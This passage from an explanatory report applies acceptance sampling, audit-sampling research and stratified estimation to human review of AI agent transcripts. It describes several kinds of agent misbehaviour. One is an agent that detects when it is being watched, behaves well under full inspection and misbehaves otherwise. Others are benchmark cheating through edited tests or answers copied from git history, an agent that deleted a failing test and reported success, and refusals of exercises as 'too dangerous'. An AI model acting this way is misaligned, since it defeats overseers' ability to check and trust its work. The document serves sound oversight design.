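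Suppose the example company treats a month of sessions in stratum A, the agents with powerful permissions, as one batch. It considers a failure rate of 0.1% good and 1% unacceptable. It could read 300 sessions and allow no failures, or read 600 and allow up to two.

| True failure rate | Failures in the batch | Chance of passing with n = 300, c = 0 | Chance of passing with n = 600, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
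| 0.1% | 20 | 74% | 98% |
| 0.2% | 40 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 22% | 42% |
| 1% | 200 | 5% | 6% |
| 2% | 400 | 0.2% | 0.05% |

The plans are almost equally good at stopping a batch with 1% failures, but the 300-session plan rejects 26% of good batches, while the 600-session plan rejects only about 2%. If the company has to read the rest of every batch it rejects, it would read an average of about 5,400 sessions a month under the 300-session plan when batches are good, compared with about 1,000 under the 600-session plan.

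Dodge and Romig found the same pattern in lots of 1,000 pieces with a usual defect rate of 0.45% and a limit of 3%. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed required an average of 340 inspections per lot, because 29% of ordinary lots failed. A sample of 170 with two defects allowed required an average of only 205.

But the 600-session plan is more lenient at failure rates in between. A batch with 0.5% failures, five times the good rate, passes 42% of the time. A company that couldn't accept that rate would need to read about 1,200 sessions, still allowing two failures, to cut the chance of passing to 6%. It would then reject 12% of good batches.

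If reviewers recognise only half of the failures they read, a batch with a 1% failure rate passes the 600-session plan 42% of the time instead of 6%.

Rejection is also harder to carry out than in a factory. The company can read only 600 sessions a month, so it can't check another 19,400, and the sessions have already happened, so it can't keep the failures from its users. It could instead restrict the agents' permissions, undo a recent update or search the log for similar cases. Acceptance sampling fits better when the company can hold the output until it decides, as with unmerged code changes or unsent letters.

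### What the acceptance quality limit does not promise

Manufacturers usually choose a plan by its *acceptance quality limit*, or AQL. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the final draft of the current standard, defines this as the "worst tolerable quality level" for a continuing series of batches. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* places the AQL at the producer's end of the operating characteristic curve, where batches should usually pass. The buyer sets a higher limit, at which batches should rarely pass. In the 600-session plan, the AQL could be 0.1% and the buyer's limit 1%.

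A company that advertises "inspection at an AQL of 0.1%" is therefore not promising that every accepted batch has at most 0.1% failures. An AQL also does not entitle a supplier to deliver that many defects. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) denies contractors the right to supply any defective item. Its plans cover only AQLs of 0.01% or higher, so they would not suit a failure that a company could tolerate only once in a million actions.

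ISO adds that the AQL has meaning only when inspectors follow rules for tightening inspection after bad results. Without those rules, a supplier could keep sending batches with 0.5% failures and have 42% of the batches accepted.

### Switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection

SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out when inspectors should change to a stricter or more lenient plan:

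| Current inspection | What happens | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail | Tightened inspection |
| Tightened | Five consecutive batches pass | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | Five batches fail | Stop accepting batches by sample |
| Normal | The switching score reaches 30 | Reduced inspection |
| Reduced | One batch fails | Normal inspection |

The switching score is a running tally that grows while batches pass comfortably. Reduced inspection uses smaller samples, which saves work but raises the consumer's risk. Tightened inspection is deliberately severe. BSI's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1996), a guide to the ISO system, states that a producer with two recent failures "forfeits the right to the benefit of the doubt".

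With the 600-session plan, a service that consistently failed 0.5% of sessions would have an 89% chance of moving to tightened inspection within five batches, compared with 0.5% for a service that failed 0.1% of sessions. If tightened inspection allowed one failure in 600 sessions instead of two, the service with the 0.5% failure rate would pass only 20% of its batches and would almost certainly have five failed batches before it had five consecutive passes. With the 300-session plan, even a good service with a 0.1% failure rate would have a 39% chance of moving to tightened inspection within five batches, so the rules are only useful if the basic plan rarely rejects good batches.

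The standard's new edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds *skip-lot* inspection. After ten consecutive batches with good enough results, a qualified producer can have only two in every five batches inspected, chosen at random. This is risky for AI services because a faulty update could fall in a skipped batch. Since drawing sessions from a log takes little effort, the company would do better to read a few from every batch.

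### Dodge's plan for a continuous stream

Agents don't always produce work in convenient batches. Dodge proposed a plan for continuous production in 1943, which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes in two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i consecutive items are clean.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction f of the items. When one fails, return immediately to step 1.

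If items fail independently at a rate p, the share of all items inspected in the long run is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

The formula comes from averaging over one full cycle. Step 1 lasts an average of u = (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) / (p(1 − p)ⁱ) items, and step 2 lasts an average of v = 1 / (f × p) items, of which the inspector checks a fraction f. The share inspected is therefore (u + fv) / (u + v), which simplifies to F. If the inspector corrects every failure found, the remaining failures make up p(1 − F) of the output.

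The example company could apply this to agents' requests to delete files. A person would approve or block each request until 200 in a row were acceptable, then check one in 50 at random and let the others through.

| True failure rate | Share of requests checked | Bad deletions as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.87% |
| 1.55% | 32% | 1.06% |
| 2% | 54% | 0.93% |
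| 3% | 90% | 0.30% |

Checking increases as the agents get worse, so the long-run share of bad deletions never exceeds about 1.06%. Dodge called this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*. Lowering it to 0.1% while still checking one request in 50 would require a run of about 2,130 clean requests. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, reviewers would check about 7,400 requests on average before they saw such a run.

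The plan is slow to catch a sudden fault. Each bad request has a 1-in-50 chance of being checked, so on average 49 get through before a reviewer catches one, whatever the failure rate. A company that couldn't tolerate 49 wrongful deletions would need to check a larger fraction. It should also return to step 1 after every update to the model, without waiting for a failure. With weekly updates, that alone would mean at least 800 checks a month, although judging one request takes less time than reading a session.

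According to Hryniewicz, the plan's weakest point is that a single failure brings back full inspection, which makes staffing difficult. In a 1951 variant by Dodge and Mary Torrey, full inspection resumes only if a second failure occurs within a set number of further items.

The independence assumption matters more for AI. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without stable production, but a different one. Hryniewicz gives the worst case as

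(1/f − 1) / (1/f + i)

For the deletion requests this is 49 / 250, or 19.6%, instead of 1.06%. An agent would reach 19.6% by behaving well for 200 requests while people checked everything, then making only bad requests until someone caught one. Statisticians have compared this to an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector, and critics consider it hardly realistic. The criticism is fair for a machine making telephone parts, but an AI agent might be able to tell when people were checking it, for example if approvals took minutes during full inspection and were instant otherwise. The company could make this harder by giving every request the same delay.

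### Deming's case for inspecting all or nothing

W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician known for teaching quality control in postwar Japan, argued in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) that a buyer should usually inspect everything or nothing. Suppose that checking an item costs k₁, letting a failure through costs k₂, and items fail at a steady rate p. If the buyer inspects a share s of the items, the average cost per item is

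s × k₁ + (1 − s) × p × k₂

This is a straight line in s, so the lowest cost is always at one end. The buyer should inspect everything if p is above k₁ / k₂ and nothing if it is below. If a review costs $10 and a missed failure costs $5,000, the threshold is 0.2%, so the example company should review all of stratum A, which fails at 1%, and none of strata B and C.

Deming's reasoning also undermines the case for rejecting batches. When every item has the same independent chance of failing, the failures in a sample provide no information about the rest of the batch. The remaining items in a rejected batch are therefore no worse on average than those in an accepted one, so inspecting them is no more worthwhile.

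But this argument holds only if the failure rate is steady and at least roughly known. Dodge and Romig designed their tables to be safe even when quality varies, because good lots usually pass and bad ones are usually inspected in full. Suppose nine in ten monthly batches have a 0.1% failure rate and the tenth, after a faulty update, has a 2% rate. The 600-session plan would almost always catch the bad batch while passing 98% of the good ones.

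Deming's rule is most useful for an old, stable workflow whose failure rate the company knows well. Even there, he wanted buyers to keep inspecting some incoming material for information. For a new model, the company would need a random sample to find out whether the failure rate was above or below the rule's cutoff. Full review of stratum A would also take more than 3,300 hours a month at ten minutes a session, so people could not do it without automated help.

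### Batches when the model keeps changing

ISO intends its sampling plans for a series of batches from one producer using one process. An AI company might change its model, its prompts or its agents' tools every week, so its batches might not come from one process. BSI warns that mixing sources can hide mediocre items among excellent ones, or cause good items to be rejected along with bad ones.

Suppose a new prompt goes live for the last 5,000 of the month's 20,000 sessions and raises their failure rate from 0.1% to 2%. The full batch then has 115 failures, or 0.575%, and the 600-session plan passes it about a third of the time. If the company treated the last 5,000 sessions as a separate batch and read 600 of them, that batch would almost never pass.

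A random sample from a mixed batch still has the stated risks for that batch's overall failure rate. Dodge and Romig recommend sampling each part in proportion to its size when the parts may differ. But when versions are mixed, the team can't tell which one failed or rely on past results to predict next month's.

Separate batches solve this but require many more reviews, because the sample size depends very little on the size of the batch. Four weekly batches with 600 reviews each would need 2,400 reviews a month, four times the company's capacity. A reasonable compromise is to start a new batch, and a new switching history, whenever the model or its permissions change, but not after every correction to a prompt. The company has to judge which changes matter, so it should write down its criteria before seeing the results.

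### Failures for which no allowance is defensible

With an acceptance number of two, the company must pass a batch even if it finds two failures in the sample. That may be reasonable if an agent forgot to update two tickets, but not if it deleted two customers' databases. Dodge and Romig noted that sampling may not suit vital characteristics when full inspection is feasible. BSI says that some defects are so important that inspectors have to examine every item, unless the test destroys it.

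Some buyers set the acceptance number to zero for everything. GD-OTS's *Inspection Sampling Plan C=0* (2021), a defence manufacturer's rule for its suppliers, requires that if any sampled item is defective in some characteristic, the entire lot be inspected for that characteristic. This avoids knowingly accepting a lot with an uncorrected defect, but accepted lots may still contain defects. In the 300-session plan, which allows no failures, a batch with 20 failures passes 74% of the time.

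The company can use different rules for different kinds of failure in the same sample. ISO allows a separate AQL for each class of defect, and the Department of Defense applies the switching rules to each class independently. A team reading 600 sessions could allow two minor failures and no severe ones, and search the whole log if it finds a severe one. To prevent severe failures, the company would still need a control on every action, such as a program that blocks the deletion of any database without a recent backup. BSI warns that full human inspection can become superficial when money, time or staff run short, so it is not a dependable substitute.

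### A proposal for agent output

*Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a 2026 post on the software practitioner's blog tianpan.co, proposes that companies apply these methods to AI agents. It criticises teams that review whatever looks important and merge the rest once automated tests pass. Such teams don't know what share of the work they inspect, so they would not notice if the failure rate doubled. The post cites a study of agent-written code changes in popular open-source projects, which found that 61% of the changes had no recorded review.

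The post suggests batches such as one week's routine software updates from a single workflow, or one day's 500 summaries of support tickets. The company would set an AQL for each type of output, perhaps 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. If too many code changes in a sample were faulty, a person would review the rest of the batch and check the workflow's recent merges.

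Code changes suit acceptance sampling because reviewers can hold them back, and a weekly batch may be small enough to read in full after a rejection. tianpan.co is also right to object to reviewing a fixed percentage of every batch, because the chance of passing then depends on the batch's size. With a 1% sample and no failures allowed, a batch of 500 with five failures would pass 95% of the time, while a batch of 20,000 with the same failure rate would pass 13% of the time.

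The post is less convincing about rare, costly mistakes. With the sample it mentions, 50 from a batch of 500, a random draw would have a 59% chance of missing all the errors if five of the 500 refund decisions were wrong, which is ten times the proposed AQL. According to the post, almost nobody in AI engineering has adopted acceptance sampling, so its case rests mainly on experience in manufacturing. A company could test the idea cheaply by applying a plan to old batches that people have already reviewed in full and counting how many bad ones would have passed.

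## What judgmental selection finds and how it misleads

Acceptance plans and upper limits depend on random samples, which usually miss rare failures. Reviewers who look where they expect trouble can find them much sooner. But their results are harder to interpret, and studies of auditors show that people often choose samples badly without noticing.

### How much faster a guided search can be

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, measured the difference on coding agents. Their tool, also called Hodoscope, suggests which agent actions a person should read first. It doesn't try to decide which actions are bad. It looks for actions that are much more common in one group of runs than in others, such as a new model's runs compared with older models' runs on the same tasks. It works in five steps:

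1. Split each run into single actions, such as one command.
2. Have a language model summarise what the agent did and why, in about ten words each, leaving out details of the particular task.
3. Place the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
4. At each point on the map, take the density of the group under study and subtract the average density of the other groups.
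5. Pick actions one at a time, favouring those that have a large density difference and lie far from the actions already picked.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on three collections of runs in which agents had cheated. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. In the other two collections, Commit0 and SWE-bench, agents had copied the right answer from a project's history of changes. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, to reach the first bad one.

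| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Variety only | 11 | 149 | 40 |

In ImpossibleBench, 1.1% of the actions were bad, so finding the first bad one by reviewing actions in random order should take about 1 / 0.011 = 91 actions. The observed number matched this estimate, compared with four actions when using Hodoscope.

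The "variety only" order picks whichever action is most unlike those already read, as many reviewers probably try to do. On average, it did worse than random in all three collections, probably because the bad actions resembled one another. A method that avoids similar items mostly picks harmless oddities and rarely picks from the cluster that contains the cheating. The results varied a lot between repetitions, so the size of the disadvantage is uncertain.

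The comparison favours Hodoscope in one respect, because an automated rule decided when the reading order had reached a bad action. The results therefore hold for a reviewer who recognises cheating on sight, which isn't always easy. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking through a project's history, the model called it "a routine investigation step" until they gave it a report explaining the exploit. Two of the researchers had helped to create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like.

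The Commit0 result is more impressive because nobody had reported the problem before. The benchmark asks agents to rewrite code that its designers removed from a software library, but the original code was still in the project's history. Hodoscope's map showed a cluster of history searches distinctive to one model, MiniMax-M2.5, and the researchers worked out what was happening in less than ten minutes. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

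The tool needs at least two groups to compare, and it loses much of its advantage when a failure is equally common in all of them. If the example company compared this month's sessions with last month's, a fault equally common in both months would not stand out. A failure that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

### Cues for choosing transcripts

Reviewers without such a tool can use simpler cues. Besides the very long transcripts and very short successes mentioned earlier, Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at:

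- runs that came close to a limit on messages or steps, which can indicate broken tools or a badly designed task
- runs in which an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones
- tasks on which repeated attempts gave very different scores
- results that only just passed or only just failed

They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of a suspicious moment, to cover more material in the same time.

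In their own example, a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises. The researchers read low-scoring runs and found that the agent had sometimes declined to take key steps, calling them "too dangerous". They then searched the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which turned up a few more refusals but missed others because the models refused in many different ways.

*How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) lists other cues from live services: slow responses, unusual numbers of tool calls, user complaints, and flags from a model trained to predict failures. But a slow response may be good, users don't report every problem, and a predictive model is more likely to flag problems like those it was trained on.

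A good cue can multiply the number of failures a team finds. Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 sessions in stratum A, the agents with powerful permissions, came close to a step limit, and that these contain 100 of the stratum's 200 failures. The failure rate among them is 5%, so a team that spent its 600 reviews there would find about 30 failures, compared with about six if it drew sessions at random from the whole stratum. The extra cases would help engineers work out what went wrong.

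### People are poor random number generators

Some reviewers click around the log without following any cue, and may believe the result is as good as a random sample. W. Edwards Deming doubted this as early as 1954, and Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001) tested it in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size*. They asked 142 people to pick haphazard samples from two simulated populations, compared the samples with the populations, and found that the participants had picked some kinds of item too often.

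*Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001) reports that the size and location of items influenced which inventory bins and payment vouchers final-year accounting students selected. Students may be worse at this than working auditors, but nothing in the task obviously favours professionals, since the bias comes from some items being more noticeable than others.

Some experts had recommended samples up to twice as large to make up for haphazard selection. Hall and colleagues found that larger samples made no significant difference in one population and reduced the bias only slightly in the other. One would expect this if people keep the same habits when they pick more items. Suppose that 10% of the sessions in a log are long and fail 5% of the time, while the rest fail 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.59%. A reviewer who is half as likely to open a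 long session as a short one will see a failure rate of about 0.36% on average, however many sessions they read.

Picking from a list causes similar problems, and this matters more for AI logs. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013), a summary of later work by Hall and others, describes three experiments in which people chose entries from accounting lists. Their samples differed from random ones in several ways. The researchers had predicted this because people try to save effort and vary the sample, and they react to how entries look. A reviewer scrolling through session titles has the same tendencies. Hodoscope's results suggest that aiming for variety may be harmful even when a program does it perfectly.

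### Samples that are too small

Auditors' judgment about how much to read is also unreliable. *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance* (Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen, 2001) reports an experiment in which 149 experienced auditors used the AICPA's method for calculating sample sizes from judgments about risk and tolerable error. Many auditors appeared to work backwards, choosing judgments that led to a sample size they already found acceptable. An extra worksheet on tolerable error made the sample sizes more consistent but didn't stop this.

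Farewell (2001), in *Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors*, used software to record each step as Grant Thornton auditors did a similar task. About 30% went back and changed their inputs to alter the result. They did so equally often with their own firm's method and with an unfamiliar one, so lack of practice was not the explanation. Under the method, auditors who have tested more of a client's controls should need to check fewer transactions, but after the changes this relationship disappeared.

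An AI company could do the same with the audit risk model by choosing risk figures for its safeguards and its screen that bring the required sample below the 600 sessions it can read. Writing down the risk estimates before anyone calculates the sample size would make this harder.

People may settle for small samples because they expect too much from them. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked research psychologists trained in statistics to imagine an experiment on 20 people that had just reached statistical significance. The psychologists then estimated the chance that a repeat with ten people would also be significant. Their median estimate was 85%, but a more reasonable one was about 48%. Only nine of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%.

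Reviewers of transcripts can easily make the same mistake. If two teams each read 50 random sessions from stratum A, which has a failure rate of 1%, each has about a 61% chance of finding no failures. There is a 48% chance that only one team will find a failure. Each team might then be confident in its own result, and they might argue needlessly about which of them had reviewed the sessions properly.

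### Errors that auditors explain away

Auditors who find an error often treat it as if it were the only one. Elder and Allen (1998), in *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors*, examined the files of real audits by three large firms. The standards require auditors to project sample errors to the population, but these auditors often did not. The most common reason they recorded was that the error was too small to matter, and they did not explicitly consider sampling risk in their decisions.

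A small error in a sample can represent a large total. Suppose a random sample of 600 sessions from the example service contains one wrong refund of $40. That projects to about 1,667 wrong refunds and $67,000 a month, though the true amount could be far lower or several times higher because the estimate rests on a single case. A reviewer who ignores the error is in effect estimating the monthly total at zero.

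Auditors set aside some large errors after deciding that the cause was confined to one place, such as a single branch. Burgstahler and Jiambalvo argued in 1986 that this broke professional standards. Their argument compared finding errors in a sample to drawing coloured balls from an urn, as Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (1994) explain in *The Effect of Containment Information and Error Frequency*. Nobody who draws a black ball thinks it must be the only one, but Burgstahler and Jiambalvo suspected that the details of a real error make it seem unique and so lead auditors to set it aside.

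If they were right, reviewers of AI transcripts are at particular risk, because transcripts contain so much detail. An agent may have deleted the wrong folder after a user pasted in a badly formatted list at the end of a six-hour session. Because each of these details is unusual, the reviewer may conclude that the failure is very unlikely to happen again. But other users will have failures in other unusual circumstances, and the common cause may be that the agent never checks a folder's contents before deleting it.

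Setting an error aside is sometimes correct, and can make the estimate more precise when the auditor knows that the error could not recur. Auditors also seem to respond to some of the right signals. The 78 state auditors in *Investigating Error Projection Among State Auditors* (2003) tended to project systematic errors. In *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions* (1997), an experiment with 141 auditors, those with more experience of the task, or from firms with more structured methods, were more likely to project errors.

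Durney, Elder and Glover (2014), in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, studied 160 samples from one large firm, taken after the United States tightened its regulation of auditors in 2002. Compared with earlier research, the samples were larger, the auditors evaluated errors better, and errors were rarer. The older studies may therefore understate how well auditors perform today. But few teams that read AI transcripts work under comparable rules, and nobody inspects most of their work.

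### When each search repeats the last

A team that plans its next search from its past discoveries can keep returning to the same places, because it finds failures only where it looks and its records therefore show failures only there.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how this could happen in policing, in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran a published algorithm for predicting where crimes will occur on the Oakland police's records of drug crime, and used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. The survey suggested drug use was spread across much of the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mainly to a few areas where the police had already made many arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that the extra patrols would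 record 20% more crime in the targeted areas, its predictions favoured those areas even more strongly.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed the mechanism in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). In their simplest model, an urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of that colour. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, the police eventually spend almost all their time there. Reports from residents weaken this effect but don't remove it.

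The same can happen with transcripts. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a company has two workflows with equal numbers of sessions. Agents that process invoices fail in 1% of sessions, and agents that answer emails fail in 0.5%. The team starts with 300 reviews of each, then divides the next month's 600 in proportion to the failures it has just found. If every month goes as expected, the reviews shift like this:

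| Month | Invoice reviews | Email reviews | Invoice failures found | Email failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 480 | 120 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 533 | 67 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 565 | 35 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

By the fifth month the email agents have a third of the failures but get 6% of the reviews. If their failure rate then rose to 3%, three times that of the invoice agents, the team would have a 34% chance of finding none of their failures. The email reviews could also end much sooner, because there is a 22% chance that the first 300 contain no failures, in which case the rule assigns the email agents no reviews from the second month on.

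Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that makes discoveries count for less in places that the police visit often. With two neighbourhoods, the police record a discovery only with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's share of the patrols. If a share s of patrols goes to neighbourhood 1, and the chances of discovering a crime on a patrol are p₁ and p₂, the expected additions to the record are in the ratio

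s × p₁ × (1 − s) : (1 − s) × p₂ × s = p₁ : p₂

The shares cancel out, so the record reflects the crime rates instead of the patrols. A team reviewing transcripts can solve the problem more easily by comparing the failures found per review. In the first month the rates are 1% and 0.5%, and the expected rates stay the same however the team divides its reviews. But the team has to keep reviewing both workflows, because it can't calculate a rate for a workflow it doesn't review.

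Feeding past discoveries into an automated monitor can also narrow the search. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating they had found with Hodoscope to the instructions of four monitoring models. The two oldest models became better at telling cheating from honest work, but a newer one, GPT-5.4-mini, got much worse. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 86% of the cheating runs without the examples and only 58% with them. The researchers think the examples may have focused the model on particular tricks at the expense of its broader reasoning.

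### What random tax audits reveal

A team can't discover this kind of bias from its targeted reviews alone, because it never learns what it would have found elsewhere. Tax authorities have the same problem when they audit suspicious returns. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also audits some returns at random to estimate how much tax people underpay, and researchers can use these audits to test the targeting.

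Hadi Elzayn and colleagues used them in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023). The IRS doesn't ask for taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the difference arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-income workers.

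This might have been justified if Black claimants had underpaid by more. The researchers used the random audits to simulate different selection rules, and found that the bias depended largely on what the rule was designed to achieve. A rule designed to find the most underpaid tax would not have audited Black claimants at a higher rate. Rules designed to avoid audits that find nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax, tended to increase the rate for Black claimants.

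AI companies could make a similar mistake if they judge reviewers by the share of reviews in which they find a failure. A reviewer could score well by choosing short chats with obvious formatting errors. A colleague who read long agent runs might find nothing in most of them but discover a deleted database in one, and that finding would matter far more to the company.

Husain and Shankar advise teams to keep some random transcripts in every batch to notice kinds of failure that their current cues don't cover. If the example company set aside 100 of its 600 reviews for this, it would have a 95% chance of noticing a fault that affected 3% of all sessions. Random selection also means that nobody can be sure of avoiding review. But rare failures would still be easy to miss. At the service's actual failure rate of 0.046%, the 100 reviews would have less than a 5% chance of including even one failure.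 To combine the random reviews with the other 500 in a single estimate, the team would have to know each session's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

### Reading a rate from a targeted sample

The most common mistake is to quote a targeted sample's failure rate as if it were the system's, such as stratum A's 1% for a service that fails in 0.046% of sessions. Quoting the rate among the first items in a reading order such as Hodoscope's would mislead just as badly. The first four actions Hodoscope picked in ImpossibleBench typically included one bad action, or 25%, but only 1.1% of the whole collection was bad.

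Comparisons over time can go wrong for the same reason, even if everyone knows the sample is not representative. Suppose the company fixes a fault, which cuts the failures in stratum A from 200 to 100. In the same month, the team switches from sampling the whole stratum to using the step-limit cue, which picks out 2,000 sessions containing half of the remaining failures. The failure rate in its reviews rises from 1% to 2.5%, and the number of failures it finds rises from about six to 15. A manager looking at a chart of these figures would think the fix had made things worse.

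A targeted review can also mislead in the other direction, by finding nothing when there are failures to find. Suppose the team instead looks at sessions that ended in an error message, of which stratum A has 3,000. An error message is a reasonable cue, but it misses agents that do the wrong thing and then report success, like the one that deleted a software test it couldn't get to work. If only three of the 200 failures ended in an error message, and the team reads 600 of the 3,000 sessions at random, the chance that it finds no failures is about (1 − 0.2)³, or 51%. With a random sample of 600 from the whole stratum, the chance would be 0.2%.

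The team could still draw a narrower conclusion. If it reviewed 600 of those 3,000 sessions and found no failures, it could say with 95% confidence that at most 13 of the 3,000 were failures. Engineers could then rule out crashed sessions as the main problem, but they would still know nothing about the other 17,000 sessions.

### The case for expert choice

Defenders of judgmental selection can reply that much of this criticism is about measuring failures, whereas the hardest part of oversight is noticing new ones. Nobody can write a search query for a kind of failure they haven't imagined. The copied answers in Commit0, for example, looked like ordinary work until someone asked why one model kept reading old versions of the code.

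Experts can contribute to a review both by choosing transcripts and by reading them. An expert can notice something new in a random transcript just as well as in one that he or she picked. So the fact that experts discover new kinds of failure is mainly a reason to have them read transcripts, and only partly a reason to let them choose which ones to read.

Expert choice has a clear advantage when the failure is very rare. Suppose that ten of the service's million sessions contain a new and serious kind of failure. A random sample of 600 has about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. An engineer who knows that a recent update changed how agents handle passwords might narrow the search to 2,000 sessions. If all ten are among them, reading 600 of the 2,000 at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one. A random sample of the whole log would need about 300,000 sessions to give the same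 chance.

If the engineer is wrong about the passwords, the 600 reviews may find nothing, and the team won't know whether the hunch was wrong or the failures don't exist. The team can at least record each hunch before reading, then compare how many failures it leads to with how many turn up in an equal number of random reviews from the same stratum. After several months, the team would have some evidence about which engineers' hunches are worth following.

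## Dividing the population and sampling some parts more heavily

A team can focus most of its reviews on sessions it considers risky and still estimate the failure rate of the whole service. Every session must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and the team must give more weight to failures from sessions that were less likely to be selected.

### Weighting each failure

A failure found in a group that the team samples at 25% stands for four failures, because on average three others went unread. At a rate of 0.2% it stands for 500, and at 0.02% for 5,000. The weight is 1 divided by the inclusion probability. Adding up the weights of the failures found gives the *Horvitz-Thompson estimate*, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952:

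estimated failures = sum of 1 / πᵢ over the failures found

Here πᵢ is the inclusion probability of session i. If that session is a failure, it adds 1 / πᵢ to the estimate with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore right on average for any positive inclusion probabilities. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), a paper on correcting noisy data with an audit sample, accordingly assumes that every inclusion probability is known and positive.

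An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one month. The variance of a single failure's contribution is (1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ, which is 3 at a sampling rate of 25%, 499 at 0.2% and 4,999 at 0.02%. Suppose a group contains 100 failures and a program selects each session independently. The *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, depends heavily on the rate:

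| Sampling rate | Weight of each failure found | Chance of finding none of the 100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | Practically zero | 17 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 82% | 223 |
| 0.02% | 5,000 | 98% | 707 |

At 0.02%, the team will almost always estimate zero failures, and when it doesn't, it will estimate at least 5,000.

If the team draws a fixed number of sessions, n_h, at random from each stratum of N_h sessions, every session in that stratum has an inclusion probability of n_h / N_h. The calculation then simplifies to the *stratified estimate*:

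estimated failures = sum over strata of N_h × (failures found in the stratum / n_h)

When a program selects each session independently, the sample size varies by chance. The weights of all the selected sessions, including clean ones, might add up to 1,100,000 when the service had a million sessions. The *Hájek* version of the estimate corrects for this by scaling the weights to the true total, which here would lower the estimate by about 9%. *Don't Match the Noise* uses this version in its experiments, accepting some bias to reduce variance. If the program instead selects a fixed number of sessions from each stratum, the weights always add up to the true total, so the correction changes nothing.

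### How to divide 600 reviews

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a fixed number of reviews between strata to get the most precise overall estimate. If p_h is the failure rate in a stratum, the variance of the estimated total is approximately the sum over strata of

N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

As Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) explain in *TS-Neyman*, one more review in a stratum reduces this by N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / (n_h(n_h + 1)). The best plan assigns reviews one at a time, always to the stratum with the largest reduction. The result is close to Neyman's rule:

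n_h proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h))

For the example service this gives:

| Stratum | Sessions | Failure rate | N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)) | Reviews | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: powerful permissions | 20,000 | 1% | 1,990 | 76 | 263 |
| B: ordinary tools | 180,000 | 0.1% | 5,689 | 218 | 826 |
| C: plain chat | 800,000 | 0.01% | 8,000 | 306 | 2,614 |

With these numbers, another review would lower the variance by about 680 in any of the three strata, so moving reviews between strata would not help. Neyman's formula rarely gives whole numbers, and rounding its results can change the total number of reviews. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators* (2025) describes an exact version by Tommy Wright that avoids this by picking the largest reductions in variance directly.

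Stratum A gets 13% of the reviews although it has 2% of the sessions. Stratum C still gets half of the reviews because it is so large that a small error in its rate changes the total a lot.

The standard error is about 640 failures, compared with 875 for a simple random sample of 600. A simple random sample would need about 1,120 reviews to be as precise. But the service has only 460 failures a month, so even the best plan can't estimate that number reliably from one month's sample. The team has a 36% chance of finding no failures and estimating zero, and a 28% chance of finding a single failure in A and estimating 263. If the rates stayed the same for a year, the average of twelve monthly estimates would have a standard error of about 185.

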